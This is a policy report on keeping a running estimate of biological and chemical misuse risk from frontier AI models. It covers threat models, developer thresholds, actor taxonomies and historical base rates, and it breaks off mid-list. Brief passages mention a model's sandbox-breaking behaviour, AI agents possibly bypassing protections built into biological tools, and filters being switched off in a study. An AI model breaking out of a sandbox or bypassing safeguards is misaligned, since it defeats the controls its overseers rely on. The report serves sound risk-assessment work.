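# Keeping a Running Estimate of Biological and Chemical Misuse Risk from Frontier AI Models

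## What a standing estimate of biological misuse risk is

Biological and chemical misuse risk is the chance that people use a pathogen, a toxin or a poisonous chemical to cause serious harm. AI models now answer biology questions that most specialists get wrong, so developers and governments want to know how much the models add to that chance. A standing estimate is a judgment of how likely serious harm is and how much of that likelihood comes from AI, with a stated level of confidence. The people who maintain it revise all three parts on a schedule or when events chosen in advance occur.

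In late 2026 SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological misuse, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard laboratory troubleshooting questions on which the expert baseline is 21.6%. That was roughly three points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but the new model did a few points worse on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised biological knowledge. If a minister asked whether a mass-casualty attack had become more likely, an official could not answer from these scores alone, because turning them into a probability requires several other numbers.

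### The terms, in an invented example

Risk here means the probability of a defined harm over a stated period, together with the severity of that harm. "A 1% risk" is an estimate only if the harm and the period are specified.

Suppose a health ministry, invented here along with its figures, keeps an estimate for one threat model, meaning one stated combination of actor, kind of agent, route to harm and outcome. The actor is an individual or very small group with some scientific training, the agent is a known pathogen that spreads between people, the route is production and release, and the outcome is at least 1,000 deaths. The ministry estimates that there is a serious attempt about once in fifty years, or 0.02 attempts a year, and that an attempt without AI has a 5% chance of success. Multiplying the two gives a baseline risk of 0.1% a year, which is the yearly probability of the outcome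 if actors had no help from the AI models in question. A successful attack would kill 20,000 people on average, so the baseline is 20 expected deaths a year, although nearly every year would have none.

Then a developer finishes a new model. The ministry judges that, without safeguards, the model would raise an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 15%. This increase of ten percentage points is the model's uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with other tools such as the internet. The developer adds safeguards, and the ministry thinks one attacker in four would get past them. The other three would stay at 5%, so the average chance of success would be 7.5%. Remaining risk is the risk left after the ministry has allowed for the safeguards and their failures.

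| Invented case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Yearly probability | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help (baseline risk) | 0.02 | 5% | 0.10% | 20 |
| Model without safeguards | 0.02 | 15% | 0.30% | 60 |
| Model with safeguards (remaining risk) | 0.02 | 7.5% | 0.15% | 30 |

On these figures, AI accounts for a third of the remaining risk. The ministry knows none of the inputs well, so it gives a 90% credible interval of 0.02% to 1% alongside its 0.15% estimate. This means that, given its model and evidence, there is a 90% probability that the yearly figure lies in that range. Published intervals are about that wide. For example, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, puts the baseline for an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15% a year, with a 90% interval of 0.02% to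 1.4%.

An indicator is something observable, such as a virology score or a count of incidents, that should change the estimate when it changes. The virology score has no column of its own in the table. It matters only as evidence about the chance of success, and its link to that chance is uncertain.

### Capability, thresholds and the likelihood of harm

People often run together what a model can do, whether it has crossed its developer's threshold, and how likely harm is.

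Capability is the easiest of these to measure, but the scores still need careful interpretation. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, has the same weights (the parameters that determine how a model works) as GPT-6 Astra, with no added training. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% of answers right and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The gap presumably comes from refusals, since GPT-Rosalind-6 declined 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra 29.2%. To estimate ability that safety training may hide, OpenAI also computes a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 reached 85.0% on that score, above the 80% that OpenAI takes as indicative of high capability. OpenAI cautions in its documentation that these tests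 measure specific skills and do not fully examine the capacity to cause biological harm.

A threshold is a level, set by a developer for its own decisions, that triggers stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI described its "High" level in biology as "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" in creating biological or chemical threats (quoted in Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*). OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* safety documentation says the company applied the High safeguards to that product at launch, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. That was a reasonable precaution, but it means the label records a decision made under doubt and can't be converted into a probability. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, has the same High label (thezvi, *GPT-6.2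 Astra and Sol*), so the label doesn't show any progress between the two systems.

CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, raises a similar problem. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what higher result would have changed the decision. Anthropic had also updated the threshold a few months earlier, as its *Risk Report* (2026) shows, so a verdict can change because the threshold moved. There may be no natural place to set the threshold anyway. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous capability in biology will more likely emerge along a spectrum of uplift than at one clear point, because a user still has to obtain materials and do physical laboratory work.

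The likelihood of harm depends on facts that model tests don't measure, such as how often people attempt attacks. If the invented ministry learned that serious attempts occur once every 500 years rather than once every 50, every probability in its table would fall tenfold, even though the model, its score and the threshold verdict would stay the same. Motive seems to be scarce in the real world too. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Skill therefore can't be the only barrier, though the comparison doesn't settle much about AI, which may give skill to a different and far larger group of people.

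A high score also does not establish how much a model helps in a laboratory. Language models outscore virologists on SecureBio's test. But Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal experience in biology attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet. The trial used older models, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it is good evidence that a model can score well on tests without providing comparable uplift.

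Safeguards can also make two systems with the same capability differ in risk. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model. The widely available Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to another model, while organisations must apply for access to the less restricted Mythos. The remaining risk almost certainly differs between the two versions. Which is riskier depends on how often the blocks fail among Fable's many users and how often vetting fails among Mythos's small group of customers.

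### Language models and biological tools

"AI" in this field covers two kinds of system. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes questions in ordinary language and can explain, plan and troubleshoot. A biological tool is an AI model specialised for biological data such as protein or genome sequences. The best-known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Biological tools are harder to use. A reporter for the publication Transformer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the results.

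Language models and biological design tools tend to change different parts of an estimate. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes lowering the barriers to entry, which lets more people use existing biological capabilities, from raising the ceiling of harm, which lets sophisticated actors do things that were previously impractical. Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts, where several participants associated the wider access mainly with language models and others associated the higher ceiling with biological design tools. In the invented example, a language model mostly changes the 5% chance of success. A biological tool in expert hands might instead change the estimate of 20,000 deaths, but the ministry would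 miss that change because its threat model covers only known pathogens and lightly trained people.

This division of labour is already breaking down. According to evaluations cited by the Frontier Model Forum, AI agents (language models that can use software and carry out multi-step work) can do some of the initial work of selecting and operating biological tools. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models design new proteins using only reasoning and general-purpose code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. These are the company's own results, and it acknowledges in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that specialised models helped to supply sequences and select candidates, and that predicting a complete protein structure remained a clear weakness. Still, a keeper who files every language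 model under "access" and every biological tool under "ceiling" will now misfile some of them, so it is safer to check which number each system changes.

The distinction still matters for safeguards. Transformer reports that most biological design tools are open-source and lack guardrails. The drop in the table from 0.30% to 0.15% may not apply to a tool that anyone can download and run.

### Agents that spread and agents that do not

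A biological weapon uses a pathogen, such as a virus or bacterium, or a toxin that living organisms produce, while a chemical weapon, such as nerve gas, uses a substance that people synthesise. The Greek news site Enikos.gr makes this distinction in *New York Times*, a piece relaying that newspaper's reporting. For an estimate of mass harm, it matters more whether the agent spreads from person to person. Chemicals and toxins do not, and in practice neither does anthrax, although it is a bacterium.

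With an agent that does not spread from person to person, the number of victims depends on how much the attacker releases and how many people it reaches. The Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026); Transformer gives 14 deaths. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five.

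Each person infected with a contagious agent can infect others. Let *R* be the average number of people each case infects. If *R* stays below 1, the outbreak dies out, and a single case leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) cases in total, which is five when *R* is 0.8. If *R* stays at 2, the tenth round of infection has about 1,000 cases and the twentieth about a million. Growth slows when immunity, medical measures or changes in behaviour bring *R* down. This is why Righetti's estimate of deaths from a deliberate epidemic that takes off ranges from 100,000 to 10 million, with a central figure of 2.5 million.

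The invented ministry might also track a chemical attack by the same kind of actor, at 1% a year and 20 deaths on average. That attack is ten times as likely as the baseline pathogen attack but contributes only 0.2 expected deaths a year, compared with 20 for the pathogen attack. Developers' thresholds usually put biology and chemistry in one category, which works for deciding on safeguards. If an estimate merged the two into a single probability, most of that probability would come from the chemical attack, while nearly all the expected deaths would come from the pathogen attack.

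### Who keeps estimates, and why they go stale

Developers hold much of the evidence, since they test their own models and see how people use them. They mainly publish test results, threshold decisions and, in Anthropic's case, periodic risk reports. Governments are building their own capacity. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, and one of its two aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so most of its funds could come from companies whose models are directly relevant to that aim. Non-profit evaluators such as SecureBio supply independent measurements. Forecasting groups supply probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, helped Righetti survey biosecurity experts and superforecasters,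 who are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. Such explicit numbers are uncommon, and Righetti found only limited earlier attempts to turn test results into risk estimates.

A careful one-off assessment by any of these bodies can become outdated within months. OpenAI introduced its GPT-Rosalind line in April 2026, made it available worldwide to eligible organisations in September and released GPT-Rosalind-6 at the end of October. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days from first access to final report, and the model was released publicly four days later.

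Trials with human participants cannot keep that pace. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took place in 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published a separate analysis of the participants' transcripts, which is listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 dated from 2024 and had used models from 2022. Reassuring findings also become outdated. Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs co-wrote a review that rightly insisted that any claim about AI and biological risk needs both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. The review concluded that then-current models posed no immediate risk, but newer models have since replaced them.

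Developers also revise their published findings about older models. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected one of GPT-6 Astra's biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the original run had used web search and the comparison models' runs had not. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

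Attacks are too rare for the ministry to check its estimate by waiting for them. Suppose it wants to know whether the true yearly probability is its baseline of 0.1% or the 0.3% figure for the model without safeguards. A year with no attack has a probability of 99.9% in the first case and 99.7% in the second, so one such year barely helps to distinguish them. Ten in a row would shift the odds towards the lower figure by only about 2%, and by then the model would be long out of use. The ministry therefore has to revise its estimate using indirect evidence.

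## Choosing the outcome and the threat models

The invented ministry estimates the risk that an individual or very small group will cause at least 1,000 deaths in one year. It could reasonably have chosen a different death threshold, time period or type of actor, and any of these changes would have changed its headline figure.

### Harm, period and cause

Suppose one in ten attacks that kill at least 1,000 people would kill at least 100,000. If the ministry raised its floor to 100,000 deaths, the baseline would fall from 0.1% a year to 0.01%, even though nobody's view of the risk had changed. The right floor depends on the decision the estimate is meant to inform. Hospitals need to prepare for attacks that kill 1,000 people, while a national vaccination plan is mainly for much larger ones.

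The period also matters, because a risk of 0.1% a year is about 1% over ten years if nothing changes. Someone might also get help from a model this year and attack three years later. A hospital planner wants the number of attacks expected this year, while someone deciding whether to release a model wants the number of attacks that the model's help would eventually make possible.

The choice of cause can make an even larger difference. In an invented example, two analysts at the ministry agree on the yearly probability of a human-caused outbreak with at least 1,000 deaths: 0.1% from lone attackers and very small groups, 0.1% from larger organisations, 0.2% from state programmes and 0.6% from laboratory accidents. One analyst reports only the risk from lone attackers and very small groups, which is 0.1%. The other reports the risk of any such outbreak, which is ten times higher at 1% (probabilities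 this small can be added with little error).

AI can also change the two figures by different proportions. If a new model triples the risk from lone attackers and very small groups and changes nothing else, the narrow estimate goes from 0.1% to 0.3% and the broad one from 1% to 1.2%. One analyst could correctly say that AI had tripled the risk, and the other that it had raised the risk by a fifth.

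Published definitions vary at least this much:

| Definition | Harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 survey | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Any human-caused outbreak, including accidents |
| Righetti's report for GovAI, 2025 | An epidemic, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths if it takes off | A lone attacker |
| OpenAI's "severe harm", 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not specific to biology or to one kind of actor |
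| Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, July 2026 | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | A well-resourced team with a novel weapon |

COVID-19 caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, a range quoted in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That is 70 to 130 times the Forecasting Research Institute's floor. A chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition but not the institute's, since it would not be an outbreak. Averaging probabilities from two rows of this table, or treating the gap between them as disagreement, is misleading without first adjusting for the definitions.

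The easiest protection is for the ministry to record its four figures separately by cause, so that readers can add up the ones that match another organisation's definition. The ministry can still publish a single headline figure if the definition appears next to it.

### Building a threat model and choosing a few

Each of the four parts of a threat model determines some of the numbers the ministry will need later. The actor determines how many people might try and what they can already do. The agent determines whether harm spreads beyond the people first exposed. The route is the sequence of stages the attacker must complete, from planning to release, and it shows where an AI model could help. The outcome sets how much harm an attack must cause to count as a success.

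In its February report, Anthropic also states for each threat what role AI would play, how large the harm could be, how likely it is and why the company prioritizes it. The entry on AI's role is especially useful because it identifies the barrier a model might remove. For known weapons, the concern is that a model could raise novices to the level of experts.

Combining every actor with every agent and route would produce hundreds of threat models, far too many to maintain. The ministry can start by ranking candidates by expected deaths. Its existing threat model, a lone attacker or very small group with a known pathogen, contributes 20 expected deaths a year, and a chemical attack contributes 0.2. Suppose the ministry adds a well-funded team with a novel pathogen, with a probability of 0.002% a year and an average of 5 million deaths. That threat model would contribute 100 expected deaths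 a year, five times as many as the existing one. The two pathogen threat models would together cover more than 99% of the expected deaths on this short list. But the 0.002% is little more than a guess, so the ministry should also rank the candidates by the top of their plausible ranges before it drops any.

An estimate that is partly about AI has to consider how much AI could add to a threat, as well as expected deaths. A state programme with its own specialists might account for a large share of total risk but gain little from a language model. Anthropic puts biological agents with pandemic potential first because the harm could be enormous even if attempts are rare, and because the barriers include knowledge and skill, which AI can supply. It leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of this analysis because access to materials limits them more than knowledge does.

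Anthropic ranks chemical weapons lower, reasoning that an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic total, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. That seems right for harm on the scale of a pandemic, but the argument is weaker for a ministry whose threshold is 1,000 deaths, because one unusually effective attack might reach it.

Threat models should not overlap if the ministry intends to add up their risk estimates. A three-person cell with a former virologist could count as either a very small group or an expert team, so the ministry needs a written rule that assigns it to only one.

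### The threat models that developers use

Developers define their thresholds by an actor and a kind of help, so each threshold contains a partial threat model. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and one for novel weapons (CB-2). OpenAI has High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind has a level for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The OpenAI and Google DeepMind rows below follow their frameworks of April 2025 and September 2025, respectively. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project that surveyed twelve developers' policies as of April 2026, lists those versions.

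| Level | Actor | Compared with | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | What the public internet offers (from the February risk report) | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| CB-2 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists, with only the best AI of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
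| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or a model connected to equipment with no human intervention | No date given | A highly dangerous novel threat; for the model acting alone, a regulated or novel one |
| Google DeepMind CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | Harm beyond what would occur without the model | "Severe" scale |

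CB-1, OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's level describe roughly similar people. CB-2 and the expert part of OpenAI's Critical level both concern novel weapons, but CB-2 describes a much more specific team and measures severity against a known disaster. The other levels put no number on the harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found this to be common. They scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit, and every company got less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm that it will accept. The scores depend on SaferAI's criteria and on 2025 documents, but the table shows that the levels still rely heavily on words such as "severe".

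The comparison column matters just as much for an estimate. A model might help a novice a great deal compared with the tools of 2021 and hardly at all compared with a rival model released last month. If each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the model before, comparing each only with its predecessor will show ten small increases, although the total is ten points. Comparing every model with the tools of a fixed date avoids this, but becomes harder to test as fewer people work without recent AI. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by committing to acknowledge significant absolute risk from its models even when they add little to the risk from other developers' models. A standing estimate should likewise report both the absolute risk and the risk a model adds to that from other developers' models.

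Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026 and said the new version would better track the threat model of concern. Constantin reported that the old trigger was a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new one is a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The new threshold is harder to cross. A model that saved months of work for a team already led by a top specialist would presumably meet the old wording but not the new one, because it would not replace the specialist.

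The severity also changed. In February, Anthropic described damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but the July policy includes damage comparable to it, which makes the threshold easier to cross. The net effect of the changes is unclear, so whoever keeps the estimate should record a threshold's wording with every verdict on it. Anthropic's judgment that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, which the outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined, should be recorded with the July wording.

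### Describing the actor

Phrases such as "low to medium resourced" leave an evaluator to guess how much money, time and training to assume. Zhang found that some of the twelve policies described the actor in fair detail, while others used a single word such as "terrorists" or described no actor at all.

Zhang proposes describing every actor by six attributes, each divided into tiers:

- **Technical sophistication** runs from people who type prompts into an existing product to people who extend what AI can do.
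- **Prior domain knowledge** runs from none to mastery of the relevant science.
- **Organisational capacity** runs from a single person or a cluster of up to four to an institution of 100 or more.
- **Operational infrastructure** runs from publicly available resources to large permanent facilities.
- **Financial capacity** runs from under $1,000 to more than $10 million.
- **Time horizon** runs from under a day to more than six months.

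Five attributes have five tiers each and infrastructure has four, which gives 12,500 possible profiles, too many to estimate the risk from each. Filling in a profile is still useful because it shows which attributes a threshold leaves unspecified. CB-2's example team has millions of dollars, which puts it in the $1 million to $10 million tier or above, and its recent PhDs suggest a high tier for knowledge. The threshold's definition does not specify how long the team has or what laboratory it can use. CB-1's definition omits both of these and the budget. Two evaluators could fill those gaps differently and get results that they can't compare, even if both test carefully.

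Zhang designed the taxonomy particularly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can tighten safeguards after seeing how people misuse it, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to decide before release which actors it is worried about, including those skilled enough to alter the model. Yet Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published little about the actors they had in mind.

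The taxonomy's six attributes describe what an actor can do, but not whether the actor wants to cause harm. This omission matters more for an estimate than for a test. The ministry can use the taxonomy to set up a trial for an attacker with $20,000 and three months, but not to work out how many such people exist or how often one makes an attempt. The tiers draw on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity, but Zhang does not show that they predict who succeeds, so for now they are best used as a checklist.

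### When agents use biological tools

A threat model also has to specify which AI systems the actor has. The Frontier Model Forum argued in July 2026 that AI agents and biological tools can together create risks that neither poses to the same degree alone. Suppose an agent performs poorly on a biological design task, while a specialised tool performs it well but is too hard for an untrained person to use. Separate tests would suggest that neither system helps untrained attackers much, which would be wrong if the agent can operate the tool for them.

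The same problem affects safeguards. A tool's developer may restrict access to it or remove hazardous data before training it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, agents may increasingly be able to reproduce some of a restricted tool's functions from published material, and recent experiments suggest they may bypass protections built into individual tools. The ministry therefore can't assume that refusing an attacker access to a tool keeps its functions out of the attacker's reach.

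The brief relies on expert input, partly from the forum's own member companies, and reports no measurements of its own. It gives a reason to test AI systems in combination but does not show how much the combination adds to the risk. The ministry could add a field for "AI systems used together" to each threat model and leave the size of the effect open until someone measures it.

The forum also discusses agents that carry out parts of a biological workflow with little human involvement. OpenAI's Critical level includes an extreme version of this, in which a model completes the whole production cycle without human intervention. A threat model whose actor is always a person with a certain level of skill does not cover that case. The ministry should either add it separately or list it as an omission.

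### What a small set leaves out

A set of threat models limited to contagious human pathogens and non-state attackers leaves out chemical attacks, toxins, attacks on crops and livestock, and state programmes. Such exclusions can be sensible, but five case studies published by Anthropic give good reason not to treat toxins and states as negligible. The cases, which McPhillips reported on for CNN in September 2026, describe users whose work could support the development of biological weapons. They involved novel venoms and toxins as well as infectious diseases such as bird flu. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. That is one reviewer's interpretation,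 and five selected cases can't show how common such work is.

Developers' definitions can also lose a category over time. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The current definition of CB-2 describes a team and its budget without mentioning states. A state-backed team could still fit that description, but the definition does not address state programmes separately.

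An estimate measured only in human deaths will give almost no weight to attacks on crops and livestock, which might kill no people directly and still cost billions of dollars. The Forecasting Research Institute's alternative floor of $1 trillion in damage would include only the most extreme cases.

If the ministry simply leaves these categories out of its table, many readers will assume that their risk is zero. It could publish a list like this one, which is also invented:

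| Left out | Reason | What the ministry can say about size | What would bring it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attacks | Few expected deaths compared with contagious agents | 1% a year; 0.2 expected deaths a year | Evidence that one attack could kill thousands |
| Toxins | They do not spread between people | Not estimated; probably under 5 expected deaths a year | More cases of AI misuse that involve toxins |
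| Attacks on crops and livestock | The ministry measures harm in human deaths | Not estimated | A second floor, set in money |
| State programmes | The best evidence is classified | Rough guess of 0.2% a year | A range from the intelligence services |

The guess for state programmes is twice the ministry's headline baseline of 0.1%. An official who saw only the headline would badly underestimate the total, so the ministry should label the headline figure "risk from lone attackers and very small groups using known pathogens" instead of "biological risk". The ministry should write "not estimated" wherever it has no number, and nobody should count those entries as zero in totals.

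The list also needs a line for threats nobody has thought of. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The ministry can't reliably estimate the probability of such threats, but it can assign someone to search for missing threat models and set a date for the next search.

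## Estimating the risk without AI

Suppose a new model makes an attack five times as likely. If the yearly risk was 0.01%, it is now 0.05%, and at the ministry's average of 20,000 deaths per attack, that adds 8 expected deaths a year. If the risk was 1%, it is now 5%, and the same fivefold rise adds 800. The ministry can't judge how much any finding about AI matters until it has estimated the baseline risk, and so far its figure of 0.1% is only an assumption.

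How the ministry arrived at 0.1% also matters. It multiplied 0.02 attempts a year by a 5% chance of success, but 0.002 attempts and a 50% chance would have given the same answer. Better help could raise the risk up to twentyfold if the chance of success starts at 5%, but could only double it if the chance starts at 50%, unless it also led more people to try. So besides the estimate itself, the ministry needs some idea of why attacks are rare.

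### What eighty quiet years can show

In the roughly 80 years since the Second World War, no non-state actor is known to have deliberately started an epidemic that killed 1,000 people. If the yearly probability *p* has been constant, the chance of 80 years without such an epidemic is (1 − *p*)^80. That chance falls to about 5% when *p* is 3/80, so 3.75% a year is a 95% upper bound. This bound is weak, since it is more than 37 times the ministry's baseline. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without such an epidemic.

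For a central estimate, the ministry has to combine the record with a prior, which is its view of the plausible rates before it looks at the data. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice when there is little other information, in effect adds half an event to the count. The average estimate is then 0.5/80, or about 0.6% a year, with a 90% credible interval from 0.0025% to 2.4%. A flat prior treats every rate as equally likely at the start and adds a whole event, which doubles the estimate to 1.25% because the record contains no events.

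The record also does little to separate the figures under debate. The probability of eighty quiet years is 92% if the true annual risk is 0.1% and 45% if it is 1%. Someone who began with even odds between the two should now favour the lower figure by about two to one. Righetti's baseline of 0.15% fits the record well, but so would a figure several times higher.

These estimates give 1950 the same weight as 2020 as evidence about today's risk. If the ministry counts only the last 45 years, because biology has changed so much, the upper bound rises to 6.7% and the Jeffreys average to 1.1%. Both rise because dropping years without an event leaves less evidence that the risk is low.

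### Whether to count 1977

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in northern China and soon spread through the Soviet Union and the rest of the world. H1N1 had almost disappeared in humans twenty years earlier. The new strain's genes were almost identical to those of strains from about 1950, though a virus that had kept circulating would have mutated much more. The most likely explanation is that it had been in storage. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* concludes that it most likely escaped in a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial, and *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) calls the epidemic "probably not a natural event".

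Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) note that many samples of the virus had a trait typical of strains weakened for live vaccines. Researchers also had a motive for vaccine work, because a 1976 swine flu outbreak at a US army base had renewed interest in H1N1. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a World Health Organization meeting that April urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from the swine flu strain, because several investigators reportedly planned to develop them.

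The World Health Organization ruled out a laboratory origin in 1978, after Soviet and Chinese researchers told it their laboratories had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time. Those assurances are weak evidence compared with the genetic match. The exact source is still unknown. A human cause seems very likely, though not a deliberate release.

The death toll is less certain, and Dhawan and colleagues say only that global estimates vary widely. The illness was mild, and researchers estimate the American death rate at about 5 per 100,000 people, slightly below that of a typical flu season. In a population of about 220 million, that is about 11,000 deaths, well above the ministry's floor of 1,000. Applying the same rate to the 4.2 billion people then alive gives about 210,000 deaths worldwide, and one review puts the toll at 700,000. But another flu strain was already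 circulating and might have killed some of the same people, so a definition that requires 100,000 excess deaths might exclude the 1977 flu.

| What the ministry counts over 80 years | Events | Jeffreys average | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate epidemics by non-state actors | 0 | 0.6% a year | 3.75% a year |
| All human-caused epidemics, with 1977 | 1 | 1.9% a year | 5.9% a year |

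Counting the 1977 pandemic triples the average. If the ministry instead used a minimum of 100,000 deaths, it might give a 90% chance that people caused the pandemic and a 50% chance that the toll was high enough. The average would then be about 1.2%. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey baseline for roughly that outcome is 0.3% a year, and a single disputed event can't rule that figure out. COVID-19 is a bigger complication because its origin remains unresolved. Counting both pandemics would raise the average to 3.1%.

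None of this changes the ministry's headline figure, which covers only deliberate attacks. The 1977 pandemic belongs with laboratory accidents, for which the ministry has assumed a probability of 0.6% a year. At that rate, there would be a 38% chance of at least one such accident in 80 years, so the 1977 pandemic alone gives little reason to revise the 0.6% estimate.

### The attacks on record

Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and people than the ministry's lone attacker. Righetti puts its spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million after adjusting for inflation. Yet its sarin attack in Tokyo killed only 13 or 14 people. The original plan could have killed hundreds or even thousands, according to Transformer, but the cult failed to carry it out. The attack shows that money and intent don't guarantee mass casualties, but also that a group willing to cause them can make and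 release a chemical weapon.

The 2001 anthrax letters fit the lone-attacker category better. The suspect, Bruce Ivins, was a US Army anthrax researcher, so the case is weak evidence of what a novice could do. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera counts the letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. She also lists a *Salmonella* attack meant to influence a local election, a release of fruit flies against Californian crops and two attempts to send ricin by post, none of which killed anyone.

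That list contains one fatal attack or about five incidents, depending on the rule. Righetti also cites a jihadist in Cologne who produced ricin for a small bomb, a case that a database of plots would include but a database of attacks might omit. The ministry needs a figure for serious attempts, so it should look for a list that includes failed and foiled plots and apply its own definition of "serious" to each entry. Dividing the number of deaths by the number of incidents would be less useful, because most of these incidents involved agents that don't spread between people.

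Even a careful list will have gaps. Police may keep a foiled plot secret, and doctors may mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one. Governments also hide accidents, as the Soviet authorities did in 1979 when anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and they blamed contaminated meat. Dhawan and colleagues recount that a Russian president admitted to the accident thirteen years later. The official toll was 66 deaths, while witnesses put it at about 105. A list is much less likely to miss an attack that killed 1,000 people than a plot, so the gaps affect the ministry's figure of 0.02 attempts a year more than its count of zero epidemics.

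### Why there have been so few

Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who gave two main reasons why biological attacks are rare. First, biological weapons suit few attackers' aims. Nobody can time or aim a virus, or easily protect their own side from it, so someone who wants to cause harm will nearly always do better with a bomb or a gun. Second, the work is difficult and takes practical skill, much of it tacit knowledge that people acquire by practice and struggle to write down.

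RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these they derive a set of elements that make a technical project succeed, and they argue that language models can describe those elements in words. They then questioned three 2024 models on a virology task and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user in developing a biological weapon.

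In the ministry's terms, the disagreement is about which number is holding the risk down:

- **If biological weapons suit few attackers,** attempts are the limit. AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so the 0.02 attempts a year should barely move when AI supplies knowledge.
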